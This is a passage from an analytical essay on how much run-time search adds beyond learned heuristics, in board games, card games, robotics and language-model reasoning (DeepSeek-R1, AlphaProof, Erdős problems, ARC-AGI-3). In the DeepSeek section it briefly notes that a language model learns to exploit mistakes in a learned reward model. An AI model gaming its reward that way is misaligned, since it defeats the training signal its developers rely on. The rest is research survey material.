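In Go, systems play far better with search than without it. Silver and colleagues rated the full AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 with five seconds of thinking time per move, and its network alone at 3,055. Taken literally, that 2,130-point gap means the network would win about one game in 200,000. The network alone was still a strong player, rated close to the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, which used search and had a rating of 3,144.

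*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far training can replace search in Hex. Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes and rated a selection of them on a 9 × 9 board with searches of 1 to 512 positions per move. Ten times as much training compute cut the search needed for a given playing strength by a factor of about 15, down to the minimum of one position.

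That sounds like a good bargain for training, but whether it is one depends on how many moves the system will make. If training takes T units of computation and each search takes s, the exchange adds 9T to training and saves 14s/15 per move. It pays for itself after about

9.6 × T / s

moves. With the figures from the earlier worked example, 1 billion units for training and 10,000 per search, that is about 960,000 moves. Making the same exchange again would start from 10 billion units of training and 667 per search, and would take about 145 million moves to pay off. Each further exchange needs 150 times as many moves as the one before, so a system with a limited working life should usually keep some search.

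Jones suggests that compute used for search differs from compute used for training because a search has to improve only one decision, while training has to improve decisions in every position that might come up. The networks also learned from searches of 64 positions per move, so the trade-off was partly between search during play and search during training.

### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues made the best-known attempt to play chess without search (*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, 2024). They trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict how Stockfish, a leading chess engine, would evaluate each legal move in a position. The network compares these predictions and plays the move with the highest value, without working out what could happen after it.

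The network learned its heuristics from 15.3 billion moves, each of which Stockfish had searched for 50 milliseconds. That search amounts to 8,864 days on one processor, enough time for Stockfish to choose about 510 million moves of its own at about 1.5 seconds per position. The network still scored only 2299 in a tournament among the programs, against 2711 for Stockfish at the setting that produced the training data.

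The same network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess. Ruoss and colleagues call this grandmaster level, but Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) prefer "master" in *Beyond Search-Imitation*. They point out that online ratings run well above ordinary tournament ratings, and that nobody has tested such networks in slow games, where people have time to calculate. "Master" seems the safer description.

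The tournament also included two programs with and without search. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, scored 1777 with its policy network alone. It scored 1992 when it tried every legal move and used its value network to pick the best resulting position, and 2470 when it searched with 400 simulations per move. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same design, scored 2292, 2418 and 2858 in the same three settings. Looking one move ahead added 126 to 215 points, and tree search added another 440 to 478.

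Searchless play has improved since then. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a 191-million-parameter network on games in which Leela had searched 600 positions per move. The network's policy alone scored 2374, compared with 2299 for the network of Ruoss and colleagues on the same scale, and it used less than a fiftieth of the computation per move. Evaluating every legal move raised the score to 2466 but took 20 times as much computation.

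Imitating a search may not be the best way to learn to play without one. The network learns to reproduce the search's distribution of visits, but it needs to find the single move most likely to win if no search follows. It also learns from positions that a stronger, searching player reached. Miłosz and colleagues tried to fix both problems by having Monroe's network play against itself without search and rewarding it for winning. Accuracy on 100,000 chess puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, but playing strength barely changed. A version trained only on puzzles became better at puzzles but lost about 260 Elo points, so high puzzle scores are weak evidence that a searchless network plays well.

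More search keeps improving play over a wide range, but with diminishing returns. The engine in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) had a rating of 1,658 with its policy alone and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, which took under five seconds on a consumer graphics card. Only 137 of those 1,593 extra points came from going from 10,000 to 100,000 searches. A much smaller network, trained to imitate the full one, reached 2,873 with 100,000 searches, about 240 points below the full network with 10,000.

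A modest amount of search also can't make up for very poor heuristics. In *CHSM8* (2026), search raised the score of a program called ChessLFM from 1687 to 2001, but each move took about 30 times as long. The smallest of DeepMind's searchless networks, with 9 million parameters, scored 2403 on the same scale.

But every leading engine still searches. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, on yet another scale. When Monroe and colleagues put their network inside Leela's search, the full program gained over 100 points and later beat Stockfish in several online tournaments. The better heuristics made the searching program stronger too, so they did not remove its advantage.

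### MuZero with its planner switched off

Board games might reward search more than most tasks do. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested this in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* using MuZero, which plans with a learned model. Their eight tasks were two Atari games, a simplified Pac-Man, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9 × 9 board, and three tasks that involved controlling simulated bodies.

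The MuZero variants used search for different purposes during training and play. Scores are scaled so that 0% is the score of an untrained policy and 100% is the score of full MuZero.

- A version that looked only one step ahead in training, and acted from its policy, reached a median of 46.7%.
- Using deeper search to compute the policy's training targets raised this to 68.5%.
- Using search to choose actions during training, but not to compute the targets, gave 66.7%.
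- With both uses of search in training, and none at run time, the median was 90.3%.

Run-time search added the remaining 9.7 points, so about four-fifths of the total improvement over the one-step version came from search during training. These figures are medians, and the benefit of run-time search varied widely between tasks. It mattered a great deal in Go and in Acrobot, where a controller has to swing up a two-jointed pendulum, but added little in most of the others.

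Acrobot is a small, deterministic system, much simpler than an Atari game, so the size of an environment doesn't explain which tasks benefited from search. With 625 simulations per decision, instead of the standard 10 to 50 for the tasks in this test, the median score was 4.7 points lower. Hamrick and colleagues suspect that errors in the learned model had built up.

Replacing the learned model with the real simulator removed those errors but raised the median by only about two points. The policy and value networks then limited performance. Replacing MuZero's tree search with a breadth-first search, which tries every action instead of concentrating on those the policy favours, made performance collapse even with a perfect simulator. This was another case of the optimiser's curse, because the value network had learned mainly from situations that the policy reached and its estimates elsewhere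 were poor.

In the simplified Pac-Man, agents trained on 5, 10 or 100 mazes gained only slightly from planning in new ones, even though search ought to have its clearest advantage in unfamiliar environments. When they planned with the learned model, their scores dropped sharply beyond 125 simulations. Planning with the real simulator helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes, but the agents still did much worse than those trained directly on the new mazes. This counts against the idea that planning can replace experience, at least when the planner depends on a value network that also lacks that experience.

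### Poker and Hanabi

Hidden information makes a search harder to define. A chess program can stop searching at a position and estimate how good it is. In rock-paper-scissors, however, the value of having secretly chosen rock depends on how often the opponent expects rock, so a search cannot assign that situation a fixed value.

Poker programs deal with this by searching over beliefs as well as cards. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) uses a "public belief state", which combines the information all players can see with the probability of each possible private hand, given how the players act. In Texas hold'em a player can hold 1,326 pairs of cards, so each player's list of probabilities is short enough for a network to use as input.

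An earlier program, DeepStack, also used a value network that took such beliefs into account. According to *DeepStack* (2017), looking ahead at most four actions reduces the game from 10¹⁶⁰ decision points to no more than 10¹⁷. Considering only a few of the possible actions cuts this to about 10 million, few enough for the program to solve in under five seconds on one graphics card.

*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) directly compares play with and without search. Its program, Modicum, first computes a rough strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint, and then recalculates its play as each hand unfolds. The blueprint alone scored −57 against one champion program and −11 against another, where zero means breaking even. With search, Modicum scored +6 and +11. An average hand took 20 seconds on an ordinary four-core processor.

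How the program evaluates the positions where its search stops matters as much as whether it searches. A simpler version gave each of these positions one fixed value taken from the blueprint, and scored −10 and −1. The full method lets the opponent choose among several ways of playing on from each position, so the program can't settle on a plan that works only against one predictable opponent.

In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and can exchange only limited hints. A search method called SPARTA starts from a policy that all the players have agreed on, which lets it calculate exactly which hands a player might hold, given what the others have done. It then samples possible hands, plays the game out after each available action with the partners following the policy, and picks the action with the best average score.

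SPARTA, introduced by Lerer and colleagues in 2020, raised the best two-player score from 24.08 to 24.61 out of 25, recovering more than half of the points that the best earlier program was still losing. But the search was slow. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) reports that the simplest version took four seconds per move on five processor cores and a graphics card. Planning one move for each player together would mean comparing about 20²⁰ joint policies.

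The paper's own method avoids this by briefly retraining the policy for the current situation. It scored only slightly higher than SPARTA in ordinary Hanabi, probably because the starting policy was already so strong, but it did far better in a harder version with fewer hints. Search adds most where the heuristics leave the most room for improvement. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) also reports a large improvement when SPARTA started from a policy that only imitated human players.

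The policy can also be written by hand instead of trained. *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) lists the best scores at the time as 24.83 for three players, 24.96 for four and 24.94 for five, all achieved by a program with hand-written conventions, improved by SPARTA.

### Stratego

Until recently, Stratego was a good example for people who think that hidden information rules out search. Each player in this board game hides the ranks of 40 pieces, and the hidden pieces have over 10³³ possible arrangements, too many to list. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) called the search space intractable, and its program, DeepNash, reached human expert level with a learned policy and no search.

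Three years later, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, presented a program that does search. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, by 15 wins to 1 with 4 draws. Before each move it does the following:

1. A belief network, trained on the program's games against itself, generates plausible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces.
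2. From each arrangement, the program tries its candidate moves and lets its policy play both sides for up to 40 moves.
3. The value network scores the positions reached, and the program averages the scores for each candidate.
4. The program shifts its policy moderately towards the candidates that scored well, then picks a move at random according to the new probabilities.

The last step keeps the program unpredictable, which matters in a game of bluff. The search took about 1.26 seconds per move on one high-end graphics chip, and the program played better when it simulated more games or longer ones.

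The program samples likely arrangements instead of listing every possible one, much as the planner of Kearns and colleagues samples outcomes. Better algorithms therefore made search practical in a game where experts had recently thought it hopeless. But the win wasn't due to search alone, because Sokota and colleagues had also improved the training, which took about one five-hundredth of the earlier project's compute. The program's beliefs are also a weak point, because they rest on the assumption that the opponent plays roughly as the program would, and a person may not.

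Experimenters also have to make sure that a search doesn't use hidden information. A simulator copied from the real game contains the real hidden cards, so a program that searches in it can cheat by accident. When Hamrick and colleagues gave MuZero the real simulator for Ms. Pac-Man, its score more than doubled, but the simulator contained information that the player can't see, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible. *AlphaDefect* (2026), a program for the card game Slay the Spire 2, reshuffled the unseen cards in its searches, but still had one leak of hidden information that had to be fixed.

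### Real-time games and robot control

Programs for the most complex real-time games have mostly acted without search. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at Dota 2 in 2019, both chose each action by running a trained network. OpenAI Five made about 7.5 decisions per second. At that rate, it would have missed nine decisions during a single search as long as Ataraxos's.

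A more recent example is Generals.io, a strategy game in which most of the map is hidden. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a policy for seven days on four graphics processors, using only wins and losses as the training signal. The policy beat the two strongest human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18.

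These programs show that learned heuristics can be enough for expert or superhuman play in complex real-time games. They are much weaker evidence about what search would add, because none of these results compares the same program with and without search. DeepNash's success at Stratego without search was equally impressive in 2022, but concluding from it that search could not help in that game would have been a mistake.

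In simulated robotics, two of the best-known systems use their world models differently. DreamerV3 uses its model only in training, to generate imagined experience for a policy, which then chooses its actions. TD-MPC2 plans at every step, using a form of search that is practical for continuous actions. It samples many short sequences of actions, predicts their results a few steps ahead, and adds a learned estimate of what follows. It then concentrates further samples around the best sequences before carrying out one action. Both systems work well across a wide range of tasks, but they differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of planning.

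The robot-arm experiments of Khattar and colleagues isolate the effect of search by comparing the same policy with and without a choice among its proposals. Search raised the rate of safe completion, but errors in the simulator reduced the gain to about half of what an error-free simulator made possible.

### Seventeen tasks with unlimited retries

*Breaking the Performance Ceiling in Reinforcement Learning requires Inference Strategies* (Chalumeau, Rajaonarivonivelomanantsoa and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest gains in complicated environments. Thirteen of its 17 tasks have teams of warehouse robots fetch packages without colliding, two are StarCraft battles, and two involve routing the connections on a circuit board. All 17 require several agents to cooperate while each sees only part of the situation.

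The researchers trained policies until they stopped improving. They then gave each system 30 seconds on one graphics processor, with 64 attempts running in parallel, and kept the best attempt. Compared with a single attempt by the best policy, performance rose by between 9.5% and 126.4%. The average gain was 45% and the median about 36%.

The simplest method repeats the task with some randomness in the policy. The best method, COMPASS, needs an extra round of training, which turns the policy into a continuous range of slightly different policies. At run time it searches this range for a policy that suits the problem at hand. Because it searches over policies rather than individual actions, learned heuristics still choose every move. Continuing to train the policy on the problem at hand did worse than simple repetition in the 30-second test because the training left less time for attempts.

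These gains depend on unusual conditions, in which the system can attempt the whole task many times in a simulator that gives an exact score, and only its best attempt counts. A railway planning tomorrow's timetable is in roughly that position if its simulator is accurate, but a warehouse robot that meets an unexpected obstacle is not. An exact score also removes the evaluation errors that make longer searches produce worse results.

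Chalumeau and colleagues report that the gain grows steeply with task complexity. However, they chose their tasks because existing methods did badly on them, which left a lot of room for improvement, so the gain may reflect how weak the policies were as much as how complex the tasks are. In Craftax, a single-agent survival game that was not among the 17 tasks, 30 seconds of simple repetition still gave a 37% gain.

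### Whether the gain shrinks as environments grow richer

The table lists the measured gains, starting with fully visible board games and ending with tasks that involve several agents or physical control.

| Environment and system | Gain from run-time search | Cost of the search |
|---|---|---|
| Hex, 9 × 9 board | 15 times the search is worth about 10 times the training | Up to 512 positions per move |
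| Go, AlphaGo Zero | 2,130 Elo | 5 seconds per move |
| Chess, AlphaZero | 693 Elo over the policy alone | 400 simulations per move |
| Chess, Leela Chess Zero | 566 Elo over the policy alone | 400 simulations per move |
| Chess, 2026 self-play engine | 1,593 Elo | 100,000 searches, under 5 seconds per move |
| Eight games and control tasks, MuZero | Median score from 90.3% to 100% of full strength | 10 to 150 simulations per decision |
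| Poker, Modicum | From −57 to +6 and from −11 to +11 | About 20 seconds per hand, four cores |
| Two-player Hanabi, SPARTA | Best score from 24.08 to 24.61 out of 25 | At least 4 seconds per move |
| Stratego, Ataraxos | Strength rises with longer search | 1.26 seconds per move |
| 17 cooperative tasks, best method | 9.5% to 126.4%, average 45% | 30 seconds, 64 parallel attempts |
| Simulated robot arm with a faulty simulator | Safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0% | 75 candidates every five steps |

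The rows use different units, such as Elo points and packages delivered, so they do not form a single scale. Even so, they don't support a simple rule that search helps less as environments grow richer. Search turned a losing poker program into a winning one despite chance and hidden cards, and it improved play in Stratego, which has far more hidden information than poker. But it added little to MuZero in most of the video games, which have less hidden information than either game.

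The availability of a good simulator explains the pattern better. In chess, poker and Stratego, the program has the exact rules, can restart from the current situation as often as needed, and has seconds to decide. The cooperative tasks offer the same conditions. MuZero had to rely on its learned model. The robot arm had a faulty simulator and gained little. Sokota and colleagues likewise say that their approach suits problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed".

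How much search helps also depends on how strong the heuristics already are, as the Hanabi results and MuZero's small gains with a perfect simulator suggest. A policy that already does nearly as well as the task allows cannot gain much from search.

Real environments usually lack an accurate simulator, and many require quick decisions. DragonGod's prediction that search will play a minor part in them may therefore be right for tasks such as walking or driving through traffic, but more because of the missing simulator and limited time than because of the number of possible states. The prediction is much less convincing for problems such as designing a circuit board, where the simulator is good and the system can take hours to find an answer.

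## Language models: what extra computation per answer buys

A chess player chooses among about 35 moves, while a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. There are therefore about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible 1,000-token answers, nearly all of them gibberish. That is too many to search directly, so every method that works starts from text to which a trained model assigns high probability. The methods differ in what they do with that text.

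### Three ways to spend the computation

The simplest method is to have the model write many complete answers and then pick one. If a scoring function picks the answer, this is direct optimisation, but it provides only a small part of the selection needed to produce a good answer. Choosing among 250 answers provides about 8 bits of selection, while specifying one particular 1,000-token string would take about 16,600. A good answer needs far fewer bits than that, because many strings would be acceptable, but most of the bits it needs still come from training.

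Generating many answers and choosing among them can improve results a great deal. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested a model on real programming tasks. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt each, and with 250 attempts it produced at least one correct solution for 56%. Automatic tests could identify the correct solutions. On problems without such a check, selection by majority vote or reward model stopped improving after a few hundred samples, even though the share of problems with a correct answer among the samples kept growing.

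Tree search compares unfinished answers. In *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), Yao, Yu and colleagues tested it on a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4 proposed intermediate steps and judged which of them could still lead to 24, and the program kept the five most promising at each stage. This method solved 74% of the puzzles. Without the search, GPT-4 solved 4% when it wrote out its reasoning once, and 49% when it had 100 attempts at each puzzle and the best one counted. Tree search also optimises each output directly, with the language model serving as both policy and value function.

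Today's reasoning models write thousands of tokens of working before they answer, and reinforcement learning has rewarded the kinds of working that led to right answers. No outside program compares candidate answers, so whether this counts as direct optimisation depends on what the working contains. A model is searching when it tries one substitution in an integral, finds that it doesn't help and tries another. Multiplying 47 by 86 the long way also uses extra run-time compute, but the model doesn't consider any alternatives.

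In 2022, people relied on prompting alone to make models reason step by step. A footnote in Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, from that year, describes this chain of thought as a very basic form of direct optimisation or planning. The post also observes that programs like AlphaGo use their amortised parts in fixed places, whereas people shift between habit and planning depending on how new or difficult the task is. Long reasoning has some of that flexibility, because the model can backtrack or continue at any point, and training has shaped when it does each.

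### Why DeepSeek abandoned tree search

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of how it trained a reasoning model, describes a failed attempt to apply AlphaGo Zero's training loop to language. The researchers had the model split its answers into steps, ran Monte Carlo tree search over those steps with a trained value model as the guide, and used the results to train both models again. Text offers exponentially more continuations than chess, so they limited how far the search could expand each node, and the search then tended to get stuck in local optima. The method also depended on a value model that could judge unfinished reasoning, which proved very hard to train.

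They also gave up on process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer. In general reasoning it is hard to define a step, and harder to tell whether one is correct. Labels from other models weren't good enough, and nobody could collect enough labels from people. The language model also learns to exploit mistakes in a learned reward model, and retraining the reward model to keep up takes more compute.

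The researchers tried to keep improving a model by training it on its own tree searches, and failed, though they said this didn't prove the approach could never work. They did find that process reward models were good at ranking finished answers, and that tree search can improve answers at run time if a decent value model already exists.

The method that did work is much simpler. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first version, started from an ordinary language model and saw no worked examples of reasoning. For each question, an algorithm called GRPO does the following:

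1. The model writes a group of answers, each with its working.
2. A fixed rule checks each final answer, by matching it to the known solution or running the code, and also checks the format.
3. Training makes the tokens of above-average answers likelier and those of below-average answers less likely.

Suppose the model writes 16 answers and 4 are right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

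R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to over 70% during training. Taking the majority answer from many attempts raised it to 86.7%. The model's written reasoning also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although it was not rewarded for length.

The reasoning that DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote out was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the finished model, DeepSeek trained on a few thousand readable examples before starting reinforcement learning. It then had the model write many answers, kept the best, and trained on about 800,000 samples that included them. DeepSeek's training therefore still used some search, but only to choose among finished answers. Only the last round of training used a learned model of human preferences as a reward, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) says was feasible because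 the model's reasoning was solid by then.

### Whether the training adds ability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that this kind of training mostly makes answers likelier that the original model could already reach. Their main measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem, then

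pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The trained models did better when k was small, but as k grew, the original models caught up and often overtook them. The original models could also plausibly have produced the trained models' reasoning, and the range of problems the trained models could solve often shrank as training went on.

Training can make a model both better and narrower. In an invented example with 100 problems, the original model solves each of 60 with probability 0.3 and each of another 20 with probability 0.01, and can't solve the rest. Training raises the first probability to 0.9 and lowers the second to 0.001.

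| Attempts (k) | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 54% |
| 256 | 78% | 65% |

On this account, reinforcement learning is a very pure form of amortised optimisation, because it trains the model to write first what it could already find by repeated sampling. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's reasoning, does add new reasoning patterns.

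One reply is that a model given hundreds of attempts can reach a correct number by faulty reasoning, which overstates the original model's ability on problems with short numerical answers. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a small model for much longer than usual and on more varied tasks, and reported that it solved some problems that the original model failed on every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training on problems in a chosen order, called a curriculum. This could plausibly help, because a model gets no training signal from a hard problem it always fails, and starting with easier problems could raise its success rate on the hard ones above zero.

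The two sides may disagree less than their wording suggests. A language model gives almost every string some probability, so strictly speaking, training can only make possible answers more likely, but the size of the increase matters. If a proof has 30 steps and the original model gets each one right half the time, it will find the whole proof about once in a billion attempts. If training raises the success rate to 95% per step, the model will find the proof in 21% of attempts. For practical purposes, the trained model can do something the original couldn't, even though each step was already well within the original's reach. Yue and colleagues are probably right about the models they tested, but their result doesn't limit what training can achieve on tasks that chain many steps together.

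### Search with an exact checker

DeepSeek couldn't define a step of reasoning or tell whether one was correct. Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, removes both difficulties. A proof in Lean is made up of commands called tactics, and Lean checks each one, then either rejects it or shows what remains to be proved.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's combination of a neural network and tree search to theorem proving in Lean. The network has about 3 billion parameters. It suggests tactics and estimates how far a partial proof is from completion. A language model produced the training material by translating about a million ordinary problems into some 80 million Lean statements. Many of these are unfaithful to the original problems, but this hardly matters because AlphaProof can still practise on a mistranslated statement by trying to prove or disprove it. For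 the hardest problems, AlphaProof generates a vast number of variants at run time and trains on them before trying the original again.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five of the 609 contestants solved. With a separate geometry program, it scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Its tree search worked because Lean could check its proofs exactly. But people had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. A year later, DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points within the contest's time limit. It used long reasoning in ordinary language, exploring several lines of reasoning in parallel, and had no exact checker.

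AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches over computer programs. The user supplies a starting program and a function that scores any version of it. Gemini models are given some of the best programs so far and propose edits. The system runs and scores the edited programs, then adds the good ones to a pool from which it draws the next examples. Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard recursive method of 1969. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system with a weaker language model, needed millions of samples where AlphaEvolve needs thousands, so better learned proposals have greatly reduced the amount of search needed.

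AlphaEvolve also wrote a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. The search ran once and produced this heuristic, which the data centres now apply constantly, comparing only the options it scores.

### Sixty-eight open problems on a fixed budget

Companies announce the problems their models solve but rarely say how many others the models attempted. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark meant to fix this. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 conjectures associated with Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026 and each important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean.

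Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that only one of five models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved any problems. It disproved one conjecture for $218 and proved another for $247. The software also accidentally gave Astra a larger budget by charging it at an older model's prices, about half the real ones, so its failed attempts actually cost between $545 and $572. The extra money yielded one more solution, at $405, which the official score excludes.

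Epoch AI then ran further attempts with larger budgets and varied settings. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68:

| Conjecture | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The total cost was over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved conjecture, compared with about $10,000 in the benchmark run. Spending more does solve more conjectures, as Adamczewski and Bloom conclude, but Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures and solved none of them. If its average chance of success per attempt had been as high as 2%, the chance of no successes would have been only 3%. Repeated attempts help with problems near the limit of a model's ability, and there seem to be few of these.

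Other solutions still followed quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them by the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. We can't tell from the count alone how much of this progress came from a stronger model and how much from more computation per problem.

The exact checker also requires formal proofs, which can be much longer than ordinary ones. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI model settled a famous Erdős conjecture about unit distances with an 18-page proof. A later version in Lean ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a known theorem missing from Lean's library. Some of Astra's failures may therefore have been failures to formalise a sound argument.

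### Games whose rules the model has to discover

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives the player no instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. This tests whether it can play without heuristics fitted to the task. People can solve all of the games. The best AI score was about 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the games) and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own memory features.

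On the standard harness a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The other preserves its reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize ran both at six settings of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | With OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
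| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

On the standard harness, more reasoning raised the score from low effort upwards, and the maximum setting was also the cheapest. Presumably a model that reasons longer before each move wastes fewer moves. With the memory features, effort made almost no difference. OpenAI had seen the same pattern in July. Its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official harness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to lost context. Much of the gain from extra reasoning on the standard harness may therefore come from recovering what the model had already worked out and lost.

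At maximum effort with the memory features, Astra used fewer moves than the median human solver on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so it didn't win by trying everything. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people, and says this is still true of brute-force methods. It also warns that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals. The games are new to the player but lack most of the features that make an environment rich.

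### The dispute over inference cost

A system that reasons at length uses extra compute on every answer. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks that AI companies will find this increasingly hard to avoid. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, written in late 2025, he compared two curves that OpenAI had published for its first reasoning model. On a mathematics contest, 100 times as much run-time compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching a hundredfold increase in run-time compute takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, and matching a threefold increase takes ten times as much.

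The bargain was good at first because companies started with so little reinforcement learning. Let L be the compute spent on it and R the compute spent on answers over the model's life. Ten times the training adds 9L and, at equal quality, cuts R to a third, so it pays if

9L < 2R/3, or R > 13.5L

If L is 1% of R, the exchange is well worth making. It multiplies L by ten and cuts R to a third, which leaves R only 3.3 times as large as L. A second exchange would therefore lose money. Ord concludes that this kind of training has few cheap gains left and that further progress will mostly mean longer and more expensive reasoning.

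Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer reasoning, but disputes that the expense will last. It roughly estimates that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025 a model needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and in December another model needed 5 million. Prices per token had risen, so the cost fell about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI also doubts Ord's figure of 10,000, because he read it off a few points on charts without labelled axes, and because a newer training method improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO at smaller scales.

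Both can be right, since Ord is mostly describing the newest models, while Epoch AI is describing the price of last year's abilities. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also finds that the price of a given level of performance falls very fast, but that much of the progress at the top has required more expensive models. One reason for the fall is distillation into smaller models, which uses training to reduce the computation needed per answer, as when a Hex network learned to match the search it had imitated. Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle, and that benchmarks may overstate their abilities.

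Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that larger tasks cost more whether a model or a person does them. If a model uses twice the compute on a task that would take a person twice as long, its cost relative to the person hasn't changed. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 left this relative cost unchanged, though the post's graphs use invented data. According to *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord argues elsewhere that agents' costs may be growing faster than the length of their tasks. Redwood Research expects poor returns mainly where answers are easy to check, because people can keep adding compute there. It suggests that eight times the compute might double the length of task a model can handle, in which case a task eight times as long would take 512 times the compute.

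### Which view the results favour

Learned heuristics have so far been the more successful way to choose outputs in language models. A trained network proposes every token, and explicit tree search has worked best where an exact checker can verify the results. DeepSeek had more success rewarding correct answers than searching for them step by step. Millidge's forecast of a mostly amortised hybrid describes these systems well.

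The other side has been more accurate about how much run-time computation helps. Models often solve problems after long working that they fail at first sight, whereas DragonGod's argument about rich environments implies that deliberation should help little in a space of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ strings. One of the Erdős proofs took 41 hours. ARC-AGI-3 also bears out Wentworth's expectation that general problem-solving helps when each problem is new, although the problem-solver there was itself produced by training.

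Some of the computation doesn't compare anything, so it fits neither side. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated over 1,000 subagents for eight days to write a working operating system. If so, the agents no doubt compared some designs, but an operating system takes a great deal of writing and testing whichever design they choose.

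Learned systems can also write their own planners. In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra run code while it played. For a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find paths, then added rules for combat, then a model of how the patrols move. It also wrote a program that checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. Astra relied on heuristics from training to model the game and to decide to search that model. The search ran as ordinary code, which can examine thousands of positions with less computation than the network needs to write a sentence.

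## Whether selection produces systems that search

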